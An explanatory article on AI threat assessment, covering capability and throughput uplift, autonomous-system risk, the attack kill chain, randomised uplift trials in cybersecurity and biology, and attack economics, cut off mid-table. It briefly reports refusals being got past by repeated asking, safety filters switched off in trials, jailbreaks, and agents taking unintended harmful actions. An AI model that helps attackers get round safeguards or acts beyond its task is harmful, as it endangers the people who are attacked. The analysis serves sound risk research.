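# Capability uplift, throughput uplift and autonomous-system risk in AI threat assessment

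## Attack phases, attackers and the three categories

An AI threat assessment studies how an AI system could contribute to serious harm, and how likely and how large that harm would be. Governments, AI companies and security researchers write these assessments, mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and many of these writers distinguish three effects. Capability uplift is AI help that lets someone carry out an attack, or a step of one, that they could not carry out before. Throughput uplift is AI help that makes attacks they could already carry out faster, cheaper or more frequent. Autonomous-system risk comes from an AI system that plans and acts with little or no human direction, whether or not anyone intends the harm.

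The purpose of a threat assessment is to decide which dangers to test for and defend against first, since companies can't test a model against every imaginable misuse and hospitals can't harden every machine they own. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) write in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that Google DeepMind's work on cyberattacks aims, roughly, to help security teams learn which defences they need, and in what order, before attackers can exploit AI for sophisticated attacks.

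Test scores alone do not give that order. Suppose a model does well at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from the finished product). Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, ask whether a defender should respond by buying tools that hinder reverse engineering, rewriting the plan for responding to incidents, or perhaps doing nothing, if the danger stays within a niche. To decide, the defender needs to work out who would attack, by what steps, and where the model would help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls this "threat modeling". It advises developers to begin with the worst outcomes, drawing on past disasters such as the NotPetya malware of 2017, and to write out the attacker, the flaw, the technique and the likely damage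 for each one.

### The phases of an attack

Most assessors borrow the steps of an attack from a scheme by the American defence company Lockheed Martin, which now calls it the Cyber Kill Chain. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it from US military doctrine on finding and striking targets. They had in mind well-funded groups that spend years spying on governments and contractors, but the steps also fit ordinary crime. In an invented example, a criminal group wants an engineering firm's payroll records.

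1. Reconnaissance. The group chooses the firm and reads its website and staff profiles until it knows who handles pay.
2. Weaponization. It combines an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) with a remote-access program, and hides both in a PDF that looks like an invoice.
3. Delivery. It emails the PDF to a payroll clerk.
4. Exploitation. The clerk opens the file, and the exploit sets off the hidden code.
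5. Installation. The remote-access program settles on the clerk's computer, so that the group can come back.
6. Command and control. The program contacts a server that the group runs. Someone in the group now has what Hutchins and his co-authors call "hands on the keyboard" inside the firm's network.
7. Actions on objectives. The intruder finds the payroll records and copies them out.

The defender can defeat the attack by stopping any one of its seven phases. If the mail filter rejects the PDF, or the clerk's software no longer has the flaw, the theft fails. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months, in each of which at least one defence held. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and found that the package contained a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that has no patch yet. In March the attackers got past the earlier detection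 by using new packaging and a new delivery route for the same exploit. By June the defenders had layered their defences from weaponization through to command and control.

The three authors conclude from this that attackers have no inherent advantage. Their conclusion assumes that an intrusion is economical only if the attacker reuses tools and servers, which makes the attacker easier to detect. An AI system that could write new malware and set up new servers for every attempt, at little cost, would weaken that assumption. The account of the sixth phase is also out of date. In 2011, serious intrusions needed a person to operate them manually from that phase on, but an AI agent (a model connected to tools and run in a loop) can now take that person's place.

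Considering the whole attack chain also helps prevent undue alarm. A model that writes flawless phishing emails helps with delivery and perhaps some reconnaissance, but the attacker must still complete the other phases. How much that help matters depends on which phases were hard to begin with. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, Google's threat analysts have seen attackers try to use AI throughout the chain, from researching known flaws to searching a victim's files for sensitive documents.

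*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes a catalogue of observed attacker behaviour that complements the chain with more detail. The catalogue, kept by the non-profit MITRE, is sorted into tactics (goals within an attack, such as moving from one machine to the next) and techniques (specific ways of reaching those goals, such as a malicious attachment). A defender who knows from the chain that delivery has happened can use ATT&CK to identify the method and choose a countermeasure for it.

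### Grades of attacker and the baseline

The same help is worth different amounts to different people, so assessors grade the threat actors, the people or groups that might attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, or NCSC, used three grades in an assessment of January 2024:

| Grade | Skill and resources | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Highly skilled in AI and cyber operations, well resourced | High |
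| Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime groups | Skilled in cyber operations, some limits on resources | High |
| Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists (who hack for a cause) | Novice | Opportunistic |

The NCSC expected the uplift from AI to be uneven across these groups. Other assessors use finer scales. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for instance, uses numbered levels of operational capability, starting at OC1, and estimates how much AI raises the expected harm in each attack scenario.

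Any estimate of uplift needs a baseline, which is what the actor could do with everything available except the AI system under assessment. The choice of baseline can determine the result. In a hypothetical case, a novice needs ten hours for a task with a search engine, six with last year's AI model and five with the new one. The new model saves five hours compared with the search engine, which reflects the effect of AI as a whole, but only one hour compared with last year's model, which reflects what releasing the new model would add. The second figure is usually the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to release the model. But a developer who only compares each model with its predecessor may see a series of small increases in risk, none of them alarming, that add up to a large one.

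Baselines vary a good deal in practice. Amazon's safety framework, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Rodriguez and colleagues compare AI with human performance or with non-AI tools. When they asked experts to estimate the cost of past attacks, they told them to assume that the attacker was a cyber expert of median skill at Google, working without AI. Using one standard attacker keeps the estimates comparable, but this attacker is far more skilled than anyone in the NCSC's lowest grade, and a phase that takes such an expert two days may be impossible for a novice.

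### Where the three categories come from

Rodriguez and colleagues open their paper with a list of the risks that the cyber skills of advanced AI could pose:

- Capability uplift: AI improves people's cyber skills, "enabling more actors to launch sophisticated attacks".
- Throughput uplift: attacks grow in scale and happen faster.
- Novel risks from autonomous systems: new risks "through automated reconnaissance, social engineering, and autonomous cyber agents", which make attacks more effective and more discreet.

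Capability uplift is about more people reaching a level of sophistication that some attackers already have. It does not require new kinds of attack. If a small criminal gang could mount the kind of zero-day attack that once took a state agency, that would be serious capability uplift, even with no new technique involved. In May 2025 the NCSC forecast this kind of uplift, judging that the spread of AI tools would "highly likely" bring the means of intrusion to a wider range of state and non-state actors.

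The third definition is looser. Reconnaissance and social engineering (tricking people into giving access) are old parts of the attack chain, so the new element must be how much of the work the machine does unaided. Because the definition is worded in terms of attacks, it is also unclear whether it covers an AI system that does damage by mistake. The names began to change within months. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of AI agents in cyberattacks, keeps the first two terms but treats all three effects as dimensions of "scale uplift". It calls the third "autonomous risk emergence" and describes it as the ability of AI models to adapt to defences during an attack.

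Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) divided the subject differently in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They predicted that, without adequate defences, progress in AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of threats.

Their argument for expansion starts from two properties of AI systems. A system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. Efficiency lets more people carry out an attack, and scalability lets those who already could do so more often. Targets that were not worth the effort then become worth attacking. Their example is spear phishing, in which the attacker writes a fraudulent message for one specific victim. Researching the victim and writing something plausible used to take skilled labour.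 With that labour automated, more people could send such messages in bulk, and they might not need to speak the victim's language.

Google DeepMind's first two categories therefore both fall under a single 2018 heading, the expansion of existing threats. Brundage and colleagues used "new threats" for attacks that would be infeasible for people without AI, such as choosing a flight path for every drone in a swarm or directing malware inside a network that outside commands can't reach. They also included attacks on AI systems, such as altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. The 2025 category of autonomous systems covers some of these new threats, since a drone swarm or malware in an isolated network has to act without direct human control.

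They expected the character of threats to change, with attacks becoming more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI. Attackers have long had to trade quality against quantity. Generic phishing makes money through volume despite a tiny success rate, while tailored phishing works better but takes more effort. AI eases that trade-off by letting attackers send tailored messages in bulk.

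The 2018 scheme deliberately omits one part of the present third category, unintended harm, which Brundage and colleagues left to the separate literature on AI safety. They considered only cases in which a person or organisation uses or compromises an AI system to undermine someone else's security.

Rodriguez and colleagues credit their three risks to the risk taxonomy of Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), the company's guidance on keeping AI systems secure, and not to the 2018 report. The credit is hard to confirm, because Google's *SAIF Risk Map* lists fifteen risks, including data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from) and the theft of models, but neither capability uplift nor throughput uplift. Most of the fifteen concern harm to AI systems or the mishandling of data, so the AI is usually the thing to protect. The nearest match to the third category is "Rogue Actions",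 which Google's *Risks* page defines as unintended actions by an AI agent, "whether accidental or malicious". The framework's six general principles do not contain the categories either, although Google's summary of them justifies automating defence by saying that adversaries "will likely use AI to scale their impact". This suggests that the three-way wording comes from the 2025 paper itself.

### Expected harm

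To compare the effects, it helps to put them into one sum. In its simplest form:

Expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 actors each make 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $20 million of damage a year. If AI help doubles the success rate to 4%, the damage rises to $40 million. If AI help instead multiplies the attempts by ten at the original 2% success rate, there are 10,000 attempts and 200 successes, and the damage rises to $200 million.

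The second result is larger only because ten is larger than two. Doubling any factor doubles the total, so the formula is no reason to rank one kind of uplift above another. It does replace a dispute about categories with quantities that someone could try to measure. Throughput uplift mainly increases the number of attempts. Capability uplift can increase the success rate, the damage (if actors move up to more destructive attacks) and the number of actors. For example, 200 newly capable novices, each making the same number of attempts with the same success rate, would also bring the total to $40 million. AI could also add actors without making anyone more skilled, since Brundage and colleagues expect that anonymity and distance from the victim will make some people more willing to attack.

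The factors also affect one another. A tenfold increase in attempts gives defenders more to learn from. If the success rate fell from 2% to 0.5% as a result, the harm would be $50 million, a quarter of the first estimate. How much AI help raises the success rate depends on where in the attack chain attempts fail. If the seven phases were equally hard and independent, an overall rate of 2% would mean that an attacker gets through each phase about 57% of the time. AI help that made success in one phase certain would raise the overall rate only to about 3.5%. If nearly all the failures happened in a single phase, help with that phase could increase the number of successes many times over.

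An autonomous system used by an attacker fits into this sum as a source of more or better attempts. Harm that a system causes without an attacker does not, because the sum covers only what attackers try to do. Google's *Focus on Agents* page gives the mild example of an agent that emails the wrong "Mike" and so shares private data, and notes that people sometimes call such accidents misalignment. This kind of harm needs a separate term, which grows with the ordinary use of AI. If agents carried out a million tasks a year for law-abiding users, and one task in 100,000 went wrong at a cost of $1 million, the harm would be $10 million a year. Deterring criminals would not reduce it. Google recommends controls on the agent instead, which limit it to the permissions its task requires and make the user approve any action that changes the user's data.

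## What counts as capability uplift and how it is measured

A claim of capability uplift means little without a specified actor, task and baseline. The same chatbot may let a school leaver write working malware without helping a professional malware author at all.

The "could not" in the definition needs a time limit, because most people could learn most skills given ten years. It also has to become a rate, because researchers can't watch one person attempt the same task for the first time twice, once with the AI system and once without. They compare groups instead:

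Uplift = share who succeed with the AI system − share who succeed with the baseline alone

Unless it is due to chance, a positive difference in success rates means that some people succeeded who would otherwise have failed, though nobody can tell which ones. Many researchers report a ratio instead, which can mislead. Rises from 1% to 4% and from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but among 1,000 people the first adds 30 successes and the second adds 600.

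*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two uses of "uplift". In AI safety, the term concerns increases in human capability and whether they create risk, while in research on human performance it covers any measurable gain in performance or output. A lawyer who drafts contracts 20% faster with AI has uplift in the second sense but no capability uplift.

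### A novice who could have hired an expert

Suppose someone with no hacking skill breaks into a former employer's network by following an AI model's instructions, when they could have paid a criminal $5,000 to do it for them. Their skills have clearly grown, but it is less clear that they have had capability uplift, since they could already have got the same result without the model.

The answer depends on whether the baseline includes the expert. If the person could realistically have hired the expert, it does, and the model has only made the attack cheaper, which is throughput uplift. If the person didn't have $5,000, knew nobody to ask, or would never have dared to tell a stranger the plan, they could not have carried out the attack without the model, and the model has given capability uplift.

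Whether a model gives capability uplift or throughput uplift depends on the market for criminal help as well as on the model. In cybercrime that market is well developed. The NCSC's January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, pointed to criminals who sell their capability "as a service", and judged it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to "anyone willing to pay". Buyers of those tools would get uplift from AI without using a model themselves. An expert willing to help build a biological weapon is presumably much harder to find, and anyone who approaches one risks being reported to the police. Advice of the same quality could therefore give throughput uplift to an extortionist and capability uplift to a terrorist.

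If the police shut down the hackers for hire, AI help that had been throughput uplift would therefore become capability uplift, even though the model hadn't changed. That seems right, because the help would matter more once the alternative was gone.

### Floor and ceiling

Capability uplift can raise the floor, by letting people with little skill carry out attacks that experts already know how to mount, or raise the ceiling, by letting the most capable actors carry out attacks that nobody could mount before. The distinction goes back to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), which links each effect to a kind of AI. Language models such as GPT-4 would bring existing knowledge to more people. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help to design proteins and other agents, would let sophisticated groups create worse pathogens than any seen so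 far. Together, the two kinds of tool could make these more advanced capabilities available to more people.

Sandbrink wrote that language models "lower the barriers". The term "floor" can be confusing because some writers say AI raises it and others say AI lowers it. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a set of security tests from Meta, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) write of AI "reducing the skill floor". They mean the skill an attack requires, so this floor falls as the least skilled attackers become more capable.

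One of Sandbrink's examples is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose attempts at biological weapons failed even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink suggests that a chatbot might have filled gaps in the scientist's knowledge and an AI laboratory assistant might have helped when experiments went wrong, although the cult also failed for other reasons. Part of the difficulty was tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to put into words. Sandbrink expects AI to help with undocumented tweaks to a method, but much less with manual skill. He also says that if AI makes a feat look achievable, more groups may try it and one may succeed, even if AI doesn't improve their skills.

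By 2026 it was harder to match each type of AI tool with a single effect. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes language-model agents that do some biological design work by themselves, which makes specialised tools usable by more people. The same agents can "raise the ceiling", because experts can use them to test far more designs. An expert who tries a thousand designs instead of ten may find one that nobody would otherwise have found, so an increase in throughput can lead to a new capability.

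Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, draws a similar line in its safety tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released with the model in September, treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not novel kinds. Anthropic excludes novel kinds because it says the model still has weaknesses that "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise".

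### The NCSC's forecast by actor and phase

In its January 2024 assessment, the NCSC forecast how much AI would help each level of attacker over the following two years. It rated each phase of an attack separately, including lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network) and exfiltration (removing stolen data). The ratings, from lowest to highest, were "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

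| Grade of attacker | Reconnaissance | Tricking people and getting passwords | Malware and exploits | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate | Uplift | Realistic possibility | Minimal | Uplift |
| Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime groups | Moderate | Uplift | Minimal | Minimal | Uplift |
| Novices (less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists) | Uplift | Significant, from a low base | Moderate, from a low base | None | Uplift |

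The NCSC expected AI to help novices most at the start of the attack chain, where they need to fool people, and not at all once they need to move through a network. It thought a highly capable state might do better with malware than an ordinary criminal group, because the state might have enough malware to train a model on.

Much of what the table's heading calls "capability uplift" is a gain in efficiency. Highly capable states could spy on targets and copy their files before language models existed. The analysts described these states' gains from AI in terms of speed and quality. They wrote that AI makes reconnaissance and social engineering "more effective, efficient, and harder to detect" and lets thieves analyse stolen data faster. They expected AI to help with malware, vulnerability research and lateral movement by "making existing techniques more efficient", and only for people who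 were already capable.

Under the narrower definition, most of the entries for states are therefore throughput uplift. The exfiltration column lists "uplift" for all three grades of actor, but a state may only be sorting stolen data faster, while novices may be doing something they couldn't do before. The NCSC's view of capability uplift in the narrower sense appears mainly in the novices' row, which records the judgement of intelligence analysts, with no measurements behind the individual entries.

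### How a randomised uplift trial works

Researchers measure uplift at the floor with randomised trials, as in medicine. They recruit people who resemble the threat actor, usually novices, check how much they already know, and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same task and internet access, but only one gets the AI models. People who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than people who don't, and random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups.

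The researchers decide what will count as success before the trial starts. Ideally they also publish that decision beforehand, so that they can't pick whichever result looks best afterwards, and have the work marked by someone who doesn't know which participants had AI. They usually record how many participants finish, how long they take, how good their work is and how far the others get. One trial can provide evidence on both kinds of uplift, because the success rate is most directly relevant to capability uplift and the time taken is relevant to throughput uplift.

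Finally, researchers test whether chance could explain the gap between the groups. The P value is the probability of a gap at least that large if AI made no difference, and by convention a result is "significant" when P is below 0.05. A non-significant result does not establish that AI has no effect, because a trial with few participants or few successes can easily miss a real effect.

### Trials in cybersecurity

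An early study at Meta used a weaker design. Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half technical staff without that training. Each spent an hour on a simulated break-in without AI, then an hour on a different one of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B model. With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase, while the experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge. Because everyone worked without AI first, practice may have improved the results with the model. Other factors may have worsened them, such as meetings that cut into some people's second hour.

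*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers divided 157 people equally into groups with and without AI, and gave them three complete attack chains to attempt. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

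On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for more technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group. These estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gave people some basic skill, or perhaps just the motivation to continue, but helped less with execution later.

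That result was already out of date when RAND published it in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results on the same challenges for Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on a computer by itself, using two Claude 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants, who had eight hours and 2025 chatbots, had mostly failed the harder challenges. The researchers used simple prompts with no real cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

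This was not an uplift trial, since no novices took part. But if an agent can finish a task from a plain request, the skill of the person making the request hardly matters, and Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the program can now do what novices with chatbots could not. The NCSC's low expectations for novices beyond phishing fit the chatbot results fairly well. They do not fit the agents of April 2026. The challenges had no defenders to detect the intruder and respond, however, so success on a guarded network would take more. (How far AI systems can attack whole networks unaided is a question about autonomous systems.)

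A hacking contest gives a larger sample with a weaker design. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour event with 36 challenges. At least one challenge was attempted by 958 human-only teams and 120 teams of AI agents under human oversight. Roughly 73% of these AI teams solved a challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams and shrank towards the top, as in the RAND trial. But the teams chose whether to use AI, and teams that can set up an agent may well be more skilled than those that can't.

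### Trials in biology

Biology has a longer series of trials, and the early ones were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several. In 2024, neither a randomised exercise with 15 small teams (P = 0.64) nor an Anthropic trial with 30 experts found a significant gain from adding language models to web access. In 2025, Anthropic found no evidence of uplift in a laboratory trial with eight people. In a later controlled trial of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, scores were 2.53 times the baseline for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4.

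Work done wholly on a computer has shown the largest effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores for experts working without AI on four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three. But the novices with AI often did worse than the AI models alone, so many of them must have ignored or spoiled good answers.

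The effect is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact figure of 4.16 is uncertain. Ten people from outside the sciences did six of the eight problem sets, alternating between working with AI and without it. The researchers randomly assigned people to AI or no AI only for the two coding problems, which went to 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds. A few participants found some of the questions online. Answering questions about laboratory work is also quite different from doing it.

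Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory near Boston for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants had five tasks, and the central three together represent the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence. They got no instruction beyond safety training and an introduction to using AI.

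Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three central tasks. This shows no sign of uplift, but nine successes are too few to rule it out. The tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate panel of forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

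The other measures favour AI a little:

- Growing cells, the task on which most people succeeded, went better with AI: 68.8% managed it, against 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session the gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%.
- The AI group reached success on that task about six days earlier on average.
- A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
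- When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The significant result on cell growth is one of many comparisons, so it should not carry much weight alone. Together, the figures suggest a modest benefit, and they make a very large one unlikely for novices using models of that date. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

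One explanation is tacit knowledge, as Sandbrink might have predicted. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give another in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND, they reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They examined one task that begins with choosing the right materials from a list, which needs only a computer. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly, yet only 12 finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the obstacle. In the notebooks, the researchers found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. Of the 29 who went into the laboratory with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded.

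People who planned correctly may already have been more able, so 41% is probably too high an estimate for everyone else. The figure still weakens the argument that the need for hands-on skill will stop novices whatever the models can do. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled people in 2025, and think a new trial could find more uplift.

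The AISI's results are already more worrying. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus than those with only the internet, and it tested this in a real laboratory. This does not contradict Hong and colleagues, because writing a feasible plan is only one step, and AI can multiply the success rate at that step while leaving the whole project nearly as hard as before.

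### What the trials miss

Large trials can't keep pace with the release of new models. METR (2026), an evaluator of AI models with a co-author on the trial by Hong and colleagues, estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quicker automated tests that developers can apply to every model. Some models would then be on sale for months before anyone had tested them on people. METR thinks this delay is tolerable if the developer can tighten safeguards afterwards. It would not be tolerable for a model that people can download and keep, because the developer could not add safeguards to their copies.

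Trial results also depend on the user as well as the model. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a failed experiment (METR acknowledges that nobody knows whether it would have). A criminal with months to practise, or with tools that somebody else had built around the model, might get more out of it.

Safeguards complicate comparisons between trials. In the RAND cyber trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those people had to ask at least three more times, so the results describe the products on sale. Hong and colleagues switched the filters off in their laboratory trial, which brings their results closer to what the models could do for someone who had bypassed the filters. The filters made little difference in the study by Zhang and colleagues, since 89.6% of participants reported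 little trouble getting sensitive information.

The participants' circumstances also differ from those of real attackers in other ways. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, to stop people from getting help, and forbade study outside the laboratory. Their baseline is a person working alone, without a partner, paid assistant or hired expert. They also paid the participants and supplied the laboratory and its equipment, which a real group would have to acquire. A trial of this kind can test whether someone who tries will succeed, but it can't measure how many more people AI would persuade to try, which is the effect Sandbrink warned of.

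Trials can also miss an increase in rare successes. Suppose that one novice in 1,000 could complete a dangerous project unaided and that AI raised this to one in 100. The number of successful novices would rise tenfold. But in a trial with 75 people in each group, there is about a 44% chance that nobody in either group would succeed, in which case researchers would report no difference.

Almost all of these trials concern the floor, meaning what novices can do with AI. METR describes the laboratory trial as a test of whether a novice could use AI to do tasks "they could not otherwise perform". It expects trials of experts who work on new kinds of weapon to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for a weapon that has never existed.

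### Zero-days and the ceiling

The ceiling is simpler to test in one respect, because researchers need no control group. If nobody can mount an attack without AI, the success rate without it is already zero, and a single confirmed success with AI would be enough to show uplift. The evidence therefore comes from demonstrations. In cybersecurity, the main candidates involve zero-days, which are software flaws that nobody has yet had a chance to fix.

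In July 2024, Wan and colleagues found no evidence that AI outperformed existing tools and manual work at finding and exploiting flaws in programs of realistic size. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal paper on civilian hackers, cites the company's report that the model had independently found thousands of zero-days across critical infrastructure. Anthropic offered early access to the model to major software firms, which could repair the flaws.

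That is a great change in what AI can do, but it's harder to say how far AI has raised the ceiling on what the best attackers can do. Skilled people were finding zero-days long before AI, and a count of zero-days measures only volume. For the ceiling to have risen, at least some of the flaws must have been beyond the best human teams, given all the time and tools they had. If nobody had reported a flaw before, that is some evidence that it was beyond them, and the evidence is stronger if experts had searched the same code for years. But a spy agency that finds a zero-day has good reason to keep it secret, so the public record understates what the best attackers could already do.

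Finding a new flaw is also different from inventing a new kind of attack. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Claude Mythos 5.1, a later Mythos model, on all the cyber tests in its system card. In the same summary, the company saw "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". A model could well find many unknown flaws of familiar types without inventing a technique that would surprise an expert.

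That distinction matters less for the floor, since a steady supply of even ordinary zero-days would bring a small gang closer to the capability of a state agency. Anthropic kept that supply from most novices when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected users. Opus 5.5 is generally available and has cyber scores at least as high as those of Mythos 5.1, so novices' access to such help now depends mostly on the model's safeguards. Anthropic seems to agree, since it temporarily gave the model a wider margin of safety against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), even though this meant blocking more harmless requests.

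## What counts as throughput uplift and how much it matters

A fraudster who already writes convincing emails gains no new capability from a model that writes them too, but may be able to send far more. This is throughput uplift, which lets attackers carry out the same attacks faster, more cheaply or in greater numbers. It should be easier to measure than capability uplift because its effects can be counted in hours, dollars and number of attacks, although criminals rarely disclose these figures.

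### Speed, cost and volume

An attacker can gain speed, savings or volume separately. An agent that works through the night may cost less than a person without finishing any sooner, and an attacker who pays for ten agents to search one network may finish sooner without saving money. Speed and volume are related by a simple equation:

Attacks completed per month = attacks under way at once ÷ months per attack

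Suppose a gang keeps four break-ins going at once and each takes half a month, so it completes eight a month. AI could double that to 16 either by halving the time per break-in or by letting the gang run eight at once at the old pace. In the first case, victims have about one week to notice the intruder instead of two. In the second, they still have two weeks, but the specialists who clean up after break-ins have eight live cases at a time instead of four.

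How much the attacker's speed matters depends on how quickly the defender moves. Suppose attackers usually start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw after five days, and AI cuts this to one. A company that installs the patch on day three was safe before but is now exposed for two days. For a company that takes 60 days, exposure rises only from 55 days to 59. Faster exploitation therefore does most harm to organisations that used to patch quickly enough. A larger number of attacks is a greater threat to the slow company, because it is vulnerable for weeks either way and whether it is breached depends on how many attackers target it.

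Volume can also suddenly overload the people who respond. A security team that can investigate 20 alerts a day keeps up with 18. At 25 a day, it falls behind by five daily and has a backlog of 150 after a month, so a new alert waits more than a week. An increase of less than 40% has delayed a same-day response so much that the attacker may be gone before anyone investigates.

Low cost changes who gets attacked. The best-known explanation of why is considerably older than today's AI.

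### Herley's argument about effort per victim

In 2010, close to two billion people used the internet, many of them without basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, explained this by the economics of attacks. Some attacks are scalable, which means that their cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's conference talk, gives the example of a phishing gang that has its equipment in place and pays almost nothing extra to send ten million emails instead of five million. Other attacks need some effort for every victim. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then:

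- for a scalable attack, C(2N) < 2C(N);
- for a targeted attack, C(2N) = 2C(N).

Either way, the reward is N × Y × V, where Y is the share of attempts that succeed and V is the average amount taken from each victim.

Herley applied this to a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent. A targeted attacker who spent an hour on each victim, at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people for the same $2,800. The spammer sent about 900,000 emails for each of those people, so the targeted attack's Y × V would have to be about 900,000 times higher to earn as much.

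Better messages can't close that gap. Herley cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, only a 4.5-fold improvement. For the same improvement, a spammer could afford to spend about $0.00002 more per message, which rules out any human attention. The targeted attacker has to choose victims with much more to steal, and has to be able to identify them. Since fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, this attacker ignores nearly everybody. Most people, even careless ones, are safe from targeted attacks because they aren't worth an hour of a criminal's time.

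The exact ratio depends on one campaign and an assumed break-even point, but the conclusion would hold despite large errors in both, unless the cost of effort per victim fell drastically.

### When AI cuts the labour

A hypothetical group of fraudsters sends false invoices to businesses. For each target, someone spends five hours identifying its suppliers and writing believable messages, which costs $100 at $20 an hour. If 2% of targets pay, the fraud is profitable only if a success brings in more than $5,000 ($100 ÷ 0.02).

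Now a model does the research and writing, and a person spends six minutes checking the result. The labour costs $2 and the computing costs $0.50, so a success only has to bring in more than $125.

| Targets | Number | Taken per success | Expected profit per attempt without AI | Expected profit per attempt with AI |
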